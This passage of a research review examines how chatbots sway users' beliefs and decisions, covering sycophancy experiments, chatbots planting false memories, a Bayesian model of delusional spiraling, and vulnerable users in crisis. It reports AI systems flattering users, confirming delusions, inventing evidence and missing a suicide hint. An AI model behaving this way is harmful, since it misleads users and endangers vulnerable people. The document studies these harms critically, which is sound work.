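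The advisers' language suggests why. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain words. Some participants described the extroverted adviser as assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. Because the experiment mixed warmth with optimism and confidence, it cannot show which quality people liked.

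The study also does not show that friendly advisers must give worse advice. Takayanagi and colleagues had told the extroverted adviser to be low in conscientiousness, which could have made it careless. They report no significance test for the gap in ranking quality, and with 31 people ranking four stocks at a time, chance could easily produce such a gap. The evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse. The study did not test whether some kinds of people were more drawn to the extroverted adviser than others.

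### Agreement and flattery

People often ask for advice about conflicts in which they may be at fault, so an adviser who always takes their side can mislead them without saying anything false. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often language models side with people whom others have judged to be at fault. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

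Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot that took their side or one that did not.

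After the live chat, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did, a 25% difference. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's sense of being right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. It is probably easier to change someone's view of a stranger's quarrel than of their own. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

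In the live chat, participants rated their likelihood of returning to the sycophantic chatbot for similar questions 13% higher. They also gave it higher scores for capability and integrity, which correspond to the two parts of source credibility. Some praised it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. This fits the UK trial on personal advice, in which people who felt flattered were more likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice.

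The results are hard to interpret mainly because the experiments had no neutral condition. One chatbot approved of what people had done and the other disapproved, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create. They also measured what people intended to do but did not check whether anyone apologized. One reply or a short chat can't show how beliefs develop when a chatbot agrees with someone day after day.

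In one of the experiments, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants trusted the adviser more and rated the advice as better. But the label made no clear difference to how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People can therefore think less of an adviser and still be influenced just as much by its advice, so labeling advice as AI-generated may do little to protect them.

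Another of the experiments gave some people a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no clear effect on how they judged the dispute. This seems to conflict with the finding that people agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, but the difference in tasks may explain it. Trivia questions left people choosing between conflicting sources, so a small influence such as tone could decide their answer. Tone may matter less when a reply plainly approves or disapproves of someone's conduct.

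Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effects of sycophancy varied with user traits, including demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. In one experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had a positive attitude to AI. In another, the effect was larger for people who considered the adviser objective, although they may have called it objective because it had persuaded them. No trait reliably changed how much sycophancy raised people's trust in the adviser or their wish to return to it.

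Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their results support this for the general population but do not show that everyone is equally susceptible. Detecting a difference between groups takes many more participants than detecting an average effect. The experiments also were not designed to compare people in crisis or with psychiatric conditions to everyone else.

### Knowledge of the user

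An adviser who remembers a person's circumstances may seem better informed and more caring. Chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations or on details users have supplied. In the UK trial, a personalized chatbot persuaded slightly more people to follow its advice.

People may not notice whether personalization has improved the advice. In a separate experiment with 29 people, Takayanagi and colleagues compared a financial adviser that used what it had learned about the investor's goals with one that did not. When the personalized adviser had understood the goals, participants' rankings of stocks matched the expert's much better (a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.11 without personalization). When it had misunderstood them, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to favor the less suitable stocks. Participants gave both advisers the same average score for knowledge and nearly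 the same score for understanding their needs. The researchers did not test whether some users were better than others at telling the advisers apart.

*Tailored to you*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in September 2026, followed people for longer. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and a control group's received no information about them in advance.

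Participants noticed the personalization, but it did little to make the chatbot more credible. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful, and these ratings rose at about the same rate with or without personalization. At the end, the researchers asked participants for unusual uses of a household object and had the AI suggest some that were impossible. People with a personalized chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group.

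At first, personalization seemed to put people off. After the first day, both personalized groups reported taking less of the chatbot's advice than the control group. The instructions that told the chatbots how to personalize their replies are a more likely cause, as the researchers acknowledge, than their suggestion that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. The group whose chatbot relied on memory showed the same drop, even though that chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

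Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking for advice from an AI chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or a subject-matter expert. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the humans. After adjusting for initial comfort, ratings in the control group were 0.62 points lower for friends than for the chatbot, 0.66 lower for experts and 1.26 lower for acquaintances.

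Personalization did not make people more comfortable with the chatbot. Over the five days, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking humans for advice, but the group with questionnaire profiles did not show the same decline for friends and experts. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a file of personal data feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

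Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't rule out that comfort with human advice would have fallen anyway, perhaps because five days of thinking about difficult relationships made people warier. It also measured what people said about seeking advice, not whom they went on to ask. The intake questionnaire covered personality and personal circumstances, but the main results don't compare different kinds of user, so they don't show whether people with few friends to ask shifted further toward the chatbot than people with many.

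## How conversation can plant or strengthen a false belief

A chatbot can change what people believe or remember without advising them to do anything. A false detail mentioned in passing may be enough. Psychologists have studied this effect in eyewitnesses since the 1970s, and *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews their work. In an early experiment, people watched films of car accidents and were then asked how fast the cars were going when they either "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Those asked about cars that "smashed" gave higher speeds and, a week later, were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. False details have more effect when people hear them several times or when the original memory has faded.

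### The Gudjonsson scale

The standard test of suggestibility, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, comes from research on police interviews. An interviewer reads a short story aloud and asks the person to recall as much of it as possible. About 50 minutes later, the interviewer asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. One of the misleading questions, from *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children*, is "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" The interviewer then tells the person that they have made mistakes and should try to be more accurate, and asks all 20 questions again.

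The test produces two main scores. Yield is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with the first time, from 0 to 15. Shift is the number of answers the person changes after the criticism, from 0 to 20. Some researchers also ask the person to retell the story a week later and count how many of the misleading details it includes.

People can go along with a false detail without believing it. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni gave the test to 229 adults in Italy (*How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, 2026). Those who thought they were prone to remembering things that never happened had higher Yield scores (a correlation of 0.34) and included more of the misleading details a week later (0.33). People who described themselves as compliant, going along with others to please them or avoid conflict, also had higher Yield scores (0.25), but compliance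 had almost no correlation with the details people included a week later (−0.03). Many compliant people had probably agreed with the interviewer out of politeness.

Older people tend to score higher on suggestibility. In *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* (2020), Biondi, Mazza and colleagues tested 172 Italians aged 55 and over and found that age was the strongest predictor of both Yield and Shift. Weaker memory and lower nonverbal intelligence were also linked to higher scores. They cite earlier studies that linked high scores to low IQ, anxiety and low self-esteem. Loftus and colleagues write that young children are more susceptible to misinformation than adults.

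These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores. Suggestibility also depends on the situation. In *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020) had people write down their greatest achievements and then gave them invented praise for their memory, after which both Yield and Shift fell.

Gudjonsson scores probably would not predict who absorbs false beliefs from a chatbot. Loftus and colleagues report that people who accept misinformation about an event are hardly more likely than others to form false memories in other kinds of test, and they question whether a high Gudjonsson score predicts suggestibility in other situations. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, a recent eyewitness experiment, found that the total score had no effect on what people remembered after reading a misleading report,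 even though the task was fairly similar to Gudjonsson's.

Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave the test to 560 students online and still found Yield and Shift to be separate tendencies. But Gudjonsson's interviewer asks the questions and criticizes the answers, whereas chatbot users usually ask the questions themselves and get agreement. Yield therefore seems more relevant than Shift to everyday chatbot use.

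### Chatbots as interviewers

The best-known experiment on chatbots and false memories used a chatbot as a police interviewer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. After a short game of Pac-Man, one group took the memory test immediately. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

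One of these groups filled in a survey, another answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. Its instructions were to confirm false answers to the five misleading questions, and it often embellished those answers. Everyone then rated whether various details had appeared in the video, and most repeated the test a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group remembered.

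| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the share of the false details that people in that group remembered, an average of 1.8 of the five per person. Chan and colleagues sometimes wrongly describe it as a share of users.

The scripted chatbot did not reliably differ from the survey, so the chat format alone made little difference. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from the scripted one mainly in giving feedback, which probably explains its larger effect. In one exchange, a participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. The exchange combined the two kinds of pressure in Gudjonsson's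 test, a leading question followed by criticism of the answer.

No human interviewer gave the same feedback, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a suggestive detective. It also provides little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots plant false memories, because this one had instructions to mislead.

The false memories lasted, but the gap between the groups narrowed. On the same day, people in the GPT-4 group had over three times as many false memories as those who had answered no questions. A week later they had 1.8 times as many, because false memories had nearly doubled in the group without questions. The first memory test may have caused this increase, since it exposed everyone to questions about things like the tattoo.

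Chan and colleagues also report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had answered no questions, with averages of 1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, any false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people with no false memories were counted as zeros. Part of the difference in confidence therefore reflects how many false memories each group had.

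People with more experience of AI in general formed more false memories, as did people with less experience of chatbots and people more interested in crime. Age, education, gender and need for cognition made no clear difference. Nor did rating the AI as trustworthy, although trust is the best-supported predictor of following a chatbot's advice. These results are tentative because the analysis tested 16 characteristics at once. The two kinds of AI experience also probably overlap, which makes their opposite effects hard to interpret. The analysis shows who formed more false memories overall, but it did not test whether any trait made the GPT-4 chatbot's effect larger.

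### False details in ordinary conversation

People are more likely to discuss an article with a chatbot than to be interviewed by one for the police. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an AI-written summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot or did neither. Some summaries and chatbots were honest, while others mixed false points with true ones.

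People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the misleading summary's effect was small enough to be due to chance. Conversation therefore seems to have planted the false points more effectively than reading did. But each group had only 36 people, and the researchers tested memory only right after the conversation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest groups. Chan and colleagues found no clear difference between their groups in confidence in accurate memories.

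*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also used a crime video, but it is not a replication of the earlier result because everyone in the experiment used AI. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and wrote a witness statement with help from GPT. About half used the ordinary version, and the rest used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. With the protocol, how clearly people felt they remembered the event matched their actual recall better. With the ordinary version, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote.

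Some users of the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed. A chatbot that has only the user's account can answer such a request only by guessing. Unlike in the earlier experiments, where researchers planted the false details, these witnesses were inviting them.

Conversation can also weaken false beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another of their unfounded beliefs with an AI that used facts to argue against it. Their confidence in the belief fell, whether they thought the adviser was an AI or a human expert. But *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Which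 way people's beliefs move depends largely on what the chatbot argues for.

### When the chatbot returns the user's own belief

In these experiments, the false belief came from the chatbot or its designers, but it can also start with the user. Suppose someone suspects that colleagues are excluding her and asks a chatbot about it. A sycophantic chatbot agrees that the exclusion looks deliberate. She takes the reply as the view of an independent, well-informed observer, so she describes the next incident with more certainty. The chatbot also adapts to her earlier messages, which are still part of the conversation.

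Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this loop bidirectional belief amplification. Their title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They trace the chatbot's side of the loop partly to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. On the human side, people favor information that fits what they already believe and may come to see the chatbot as a companion. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could strengthen the loop because, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, it lets the same themes return and develop.

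To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. The instructions varied how paranoid the user was, and the user always began by saying that the team had not invited them to lunch. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The more paranoid one side's message was, the more paranoid the other's reply tended to be, with regression coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

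The simulation involved no people, so it mainly shows that this model adapts to a paranoid user. A language model playing a user may also be easier to sway than a person, because it too adapts to the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their theory speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is. They expect it to be more dangerous for people with psychiatric conditions, but think a milder form could affect anyone. They also note that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to influence. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less.

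### A model of spiraling

It is tempting to assume that only a careless or gullible person could get caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that assumption with a mathematical model. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking that each is 50% likely. In the model's world, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

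1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of suggesting safety and a 40% chance of suggesting danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
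3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Suppose she voices a doubt about vaccines, and the chatbot tells her that a study has linked them to autism. She reasons that an impartial chatbot would report evidence of danger 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. She therefore multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 1.5:

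new odds = old odds × 0.6/0.4

The first reply suggesting danger raises her odds from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. A second raises them to 2.25 (69%) and a third to about 3.4 (77%). A reply suggesting safety divides the odds by 1.5. She becomes at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once the replies suggesting danger outnumber those suggesting safety by 12.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about where the replies come from. An impartial chatbot would report danger in 40% of its replies whatever she said, so she would gradually reach the truth. A fully sycophantic chatbot reports danger exactly as often as she voices doubt, which is 50% of the time at first, 60% after one alarming reply and 77% after three in a row. She counts each of these replies as new evidence when it only reflects her own opinion.

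Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user hardly ever became 99% sure of the false belief. This happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled the user less often, so sycophancy does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

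### Truthful chatbots and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements, so that it could only choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. This reduced spiraling but did not stop it, and the model's settings explain why. When the user voices doubt about vaccines, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support that doubt if at least one of the two pieces suggests danger, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices trust, it reports danger only if both pieces suggest it, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of the replies she gets will be true statements that support that belief.

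In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is, which she works out from its replies. She spirals much less often. If the chatbot flatters her constantly, she notices, discounts what it tells her and remains unsure about vaccines. Her risk is still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, because flattery is harder to detect when it is mixed with honest replies. A sycophantic chatbot that says only true things misleads this informed user more than one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective truth is harder to detect.

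But the informed user's remaining risk is small. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct and she starts at 50%, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false belief to about 1 in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The dramatic results come from the user who reasons ideally but wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase in risk still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

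Research on human memory also suggests that warnings partly protect people against misinformation. Loftus and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, though the results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings given beforehand helped at first but wore off. Real users may also carry on despite their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who did so in delusional conversations.

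### Possibility and frequency

The model shows that a false belief can spiral even when the user reasons correctly. The simulations differ only in how the chatbot picks its replies, which isolates that as a cause. The model cannot show how often this happens to real people. Chandra and colleagues arbitrarily chose the strength of the evidence, the starting belief and the length of the conversation, though they report that other choices give the same general pattern.

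The starting belief matters a great deal for the outlandish ideas that cause most concern. Someone who gives an idea a one-in-a-thousand chance would need 29 more replies for it than against it to become 99% sure, instead of 12. In the model, they would also voice the idea only about once in a thousand rounds, so the loop would seldom start. A real person may bring up a strange idea far more often because it frightens or excites them.

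Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should expect people to be vulnerable too. But the ideal reasoner in their argument has no source of information except the chatbot. A real person may reason less well and still be safer, because a friend or a doctor can contradict the chatbot. Estimating how often chatbots plant or strengthen false beliefs requires data from real use, such as the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed.

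All the simulated users start with the same belief and reason in the same way. With a highly sycophantic chatbot, some become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending on which opinion they happen to voice in the first few rounds and which evidence turns up. A person who has spiraled into a false belief is therefore not necessarily more suggestible than one who has not.

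## People in crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or trouble functioning. Such distress could make people more likely to follow bad advice, or it could leave that likelihood unchanged but make following bad advice more harmful. Researchers can't test this by giving bad advice to suicidal people, so the evidence comes from laboratory studies of milder distress, chat logs and people's later accounts of a crisis.

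### Anxiety and stress in the laboratory

The main evidence that distress increases deference comes from *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, in which Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer report eight experiments. In one, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either a film scene of a climbing accident, meant to make them anxious, or a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, 90% of those who had seen the accident asked to see another person's guesses, compared with 72% of the others. Among the students who asked, those who had seen the accident also moved further toward the advice, on average 55% of the way from their first guess, compared with 39% for the others.

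In another experiment, 79 students were given a math problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in the three minutes allowed. Before starting, each student received a note, supposedly from someone given more time, recommending one of five answers. Among students who heard the music from *Psycho*, 68% chose the recommended answer, compared with 41% of those who heard Handel. The students saw the advice before they had an answer of their own, as chatbot users often do.

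Anxious participants were less confident in their own judgment, and Gino and colleagues think this is why they relied on the adviser. Anxiety also slowed people on a test of attention, but that slowing did not predict how far they followed advice. The confidence explanation fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who are sure of their first answer are harder to persuade. It also fits an experiment on anger with 127 students, in which a film clip about unfair treatment made people more confident and less receptive to advice. Someone in crisis who is furious with a partner may therefore listen less than someone who is frightened.

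Anxiety also seemed to make people worse at telling good advisers from bad ones. In one experiment, 118 students estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. The researchers told some students that the adviser had come within 25 cents of the true value 80% of the time, and told the others it was 50%. Calm students gave the better adviser a weight of 0.34 and the worse one 0.11. Anxious students gave both a weight of nearly 0.6. In another experiment, some advisers stood to earn more if the student guessed too high. Only the calm students discounted these advisers' advice, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

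The calm students may have judged no better than the anxious ones. When people in a pilot study guessed the value of such jars, their guesses typically varied by several dollars, so an adviser who comes within 25 cents half the time is far more accurate. Students who gave that adviser a weight of only 0.11 made too little use of good information. Anxiety made people defer more to good and bad advisers alike, so whether it helps or hurts them depends on the quality of the advice.

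These results need independent confirmation, partly because of doubts about Francesca Gino's research in general. After allegations, which she denies, that some of her papers contained falsified data, the Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint studies came from. These doubts are not evidence against this paper in particular.

Experiments by other researchers have had mixed results. Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, put 140 people through either a harmless group task or a mock job interview followed by repeatedly subtracting 17 from 4,578. Stress hormones, heart rates and a mood questionnaire confirmed that the interview group was stressed. Participants guessed which of two bags a computer was drawing marbles from, first based on the marbles they saw and again after learning other players' guesses. Cingl expected stressed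 people to give more weight to the other players, but found no effect. The other players had no special expertise, however, so this is a weak test of deference to an adviser who seems to know more.

*Psycho* and a climbing accident made people more receptive, but *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports the opposite. People in that experiment read worrying articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. Those who had just done a stressful task became less concerned than the others, and the more their stress hormones had risen, the less the articles affected them.

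These findings may differ because people defer more when they doubt their own judgment, while stress alone has no consistent effect. The source of the anxiety may matter too. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* notes that anxiety about technology makes people trust AI less. In most of these experiments, the fear lasted minutes and was unrelated to the question, whereas people in crisis usually ask about what frightens them.

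### What the Claude logs measured

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations includes people in real distress. The AI model that rated the chatbot's conduct also rated the user on four scales, each running from "none" to "severe". The table paraphrases the top two levels of each scale.

| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired decision-making | Acute crisis or immediate danger, with judgment badly impaired |
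| Attachment | Strong emotional bond that takes the place of human relationships | Sense of self bound up with the AI |
| Reliance and dependency | Trouble functioning, and distress, when the AI is unavailable | Unable to get through the day without the AI |
| Authority projection | Regularly places the AI's judgment above their own | Submits to the AI as a master or divine authority |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which made it the most common of the four at that level. Severe "reality distortion potential", where the chatbot confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The 720 also include conversations in which the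 potential for distortion was only moderate, so these figures don't show that most of the severe cases ended in a false belief.

Vulnerability on this scale covers much more than suicidal crisis. Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 31,222 conversations with at least moderate vulnerability. Isolation and relationship trouble were the most common problems, and mental health problems were also very common. Most conversations contained no explicit sign of self-harm, though a notable number included passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead without planning to act. Most users had some human support, but it had gaps.

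The users who adopted distorted beliefs came to think, for example, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The users who acted against their values had typically sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

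### Vulnerability, attachment and authority

Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for distortion. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual distortion also rose with vulnerability, but they were more strongly associated with attachment and authority projection. This second comparison is closer to a measure of deference because it covers what users did after receiving a questionable answer. Taken at face value, it suggests that how users see the chatbot affects their deference more than how distressed they are.

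One reason for caution is that a single model rated both the user's state and the outcome. The scales also overlap, so some correlation is built into the measurements. For example, a user's belief that his neighbors are spying on him will probably make him look vulnerable, and a user who keeps asking Claude what to do scores higher on both dependency and the potential for distorted action.

The study also had no random assignment, and distressed people bring up different subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. If people in crisis ask more about their relationships, the subject alone could produce part of the link between vulnerability and distortion. A bad conversation could also have caused the distress.

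Attachment may look more dangerous than vulnerability partly because its effects are easier to see. Someone who treats Claude as a partner is likely to come back and report what happened, but someone in acute crisis may act on a reply and never return.

The authority scale also has errors. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was expert or mentor. In the second most common, users made Claude call them "Master" and serve them, which is the opposite of what the scale should measure. Sharma and colleagues attribute these cases to limitations of the classifier. With this many errors, the scale is an unreliable basis for ranking authority above vulnerability.

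A better test would have one rater judge the user's state from the opening messages and another judge the outcome from the rest of the conversation. That would keep one rater's impression from influencing both ratings, but it would not account for differences in what distressed and calm users ask about.

### Why users like risky conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their own values, probably because the researchers identified these cases partly by signs of regret. People can complain about bad advice only once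 they recognize it, so their approval is least informative when they have been misled.

Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, so the ratings don't prove that users prefer distortion. The analysis also didn't separate users in crisis from everyone else.

Companies use human preferences to train chatbots, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which of several replies people would favor. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model rewards replies that take over the user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best one. Anthropic had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It selected replies that take over the user's judgment about as often as random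 selection would, so it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

Potential for distortion and user vulnerability both became more common in the rated conversations over the year, and potential for distortion rose sharply around June 2025. This could be because more vulnerable people started using Claude or leaving ratings, or because users became more willing to disclose their troubles. New versions of Claude came out at about the same time, but the rise was too gradual for their release alone to explain it.

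### What people in crisis say they did

It is hard to tell from ratings and logs why someone in crisis opens a chatbot. In 2025, Ajmani and colleagues used the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America to recruit 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Each wrote about one memorable occasion. The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

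Most of the crises began with a conflict or loss involving someone close (40%), a worsening mental health condition (28%) or feeling generally overwhelmed (25%). Only four people described being actively suicidal, so the study provides little evidence about suicidal crises specifically. About a third of participants had no access to a friend or professional at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone.

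Many of these conversations contained little advice to defer to. People most often used them to vent (44%), while 19% asked for advice about their situation and 11% wanted information. One person whose heart rate had reached 200 asked ChatGPT why and when to go to the hospital, a question where a wrong answer could be fatal.

About 79% of people were satisfied with their conversation with the chatbot, and 60% took a constructive step afterwards: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to phone their therapist in the morning.

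None of the 53 called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept telling them to. One person grew frustrated with the repeated suggestion, gave up and went to sleep. Over half had never tried a helpline before, so their reluctance probably did not start with the chatbot. Even so, distress did not simply make them obey. They accepted suggestions such as a breathing exercise and rejected the one that meant talking to a stranger. In the UK trial, too, people followed advice least often on the problems they considered very severe, though a majority still reported following it.

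The accounts probably make chatbots look better than they are. Everyone in the survey had chosen to use one, and people who had been seriously harmed were less likely to take part or were unable to. The researchers did not see the transcripts and had no comparison group, so they can't tell how many people would have phoned a therapist if they hadn't used a chatbot. Clinicians interviewed also worried that chatbots might give therapeutic advice without adequate safeguards. But the reports of benefit matter, because a chatbot that turns distressed users away could leave some of them with nobody to talk to at the time.

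### The cost of a mistake

Even if distress increases deference, it can add only so many mistakes. Calm people in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment already followed about 80% of the wrong answers they looked at. If distress raised that to 100%, they would follow bad advice only about a quarter more often. The increase could be larger for advice about people's own lives, which they may follow less readily than advice about puzzles when calm. But the harm from each mistake has no such limit. A suicidal person who follows a suggestion to keep their plans secret may die, while a calm person who follows a poor suggestion about sleep may only sleep badly for a night.

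A crisis can also leave someone without the people who would otherwise correct the mistake. One person in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had no support except a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Ajmani and colleagues also cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when it is hard to reach a friend or a therapist.

A chatbot can endanger people in crisis even when they don't defer to it. Ajmani and colleagues describe a test by Moore and colleagues in which a user mentioned having just lost a job and then asked a factual question that hinted at a suicide plan. GPT-4o answered the question and missed the hint. It recommended nothing, so a real user would not have been following its advice. Because the answer was accurate, a skeptical user would have been in just as much danger.

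The evidence that a crisis makes mistakes more harmful is therefore more convincing than the evidence that it makes people defer more. The potential harm depends on observable circumstances, such as being alone at night with thoughts of suicide, while the evidence for greater deference comes from studies of short-lived anxiety in the laboratory and correlations in chat logs. Fear and self-doubt may still make some people in crisis much more deferential than usual.

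### The lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between. The survey of people in crisis also suggests that repeated referrals often have little effect.

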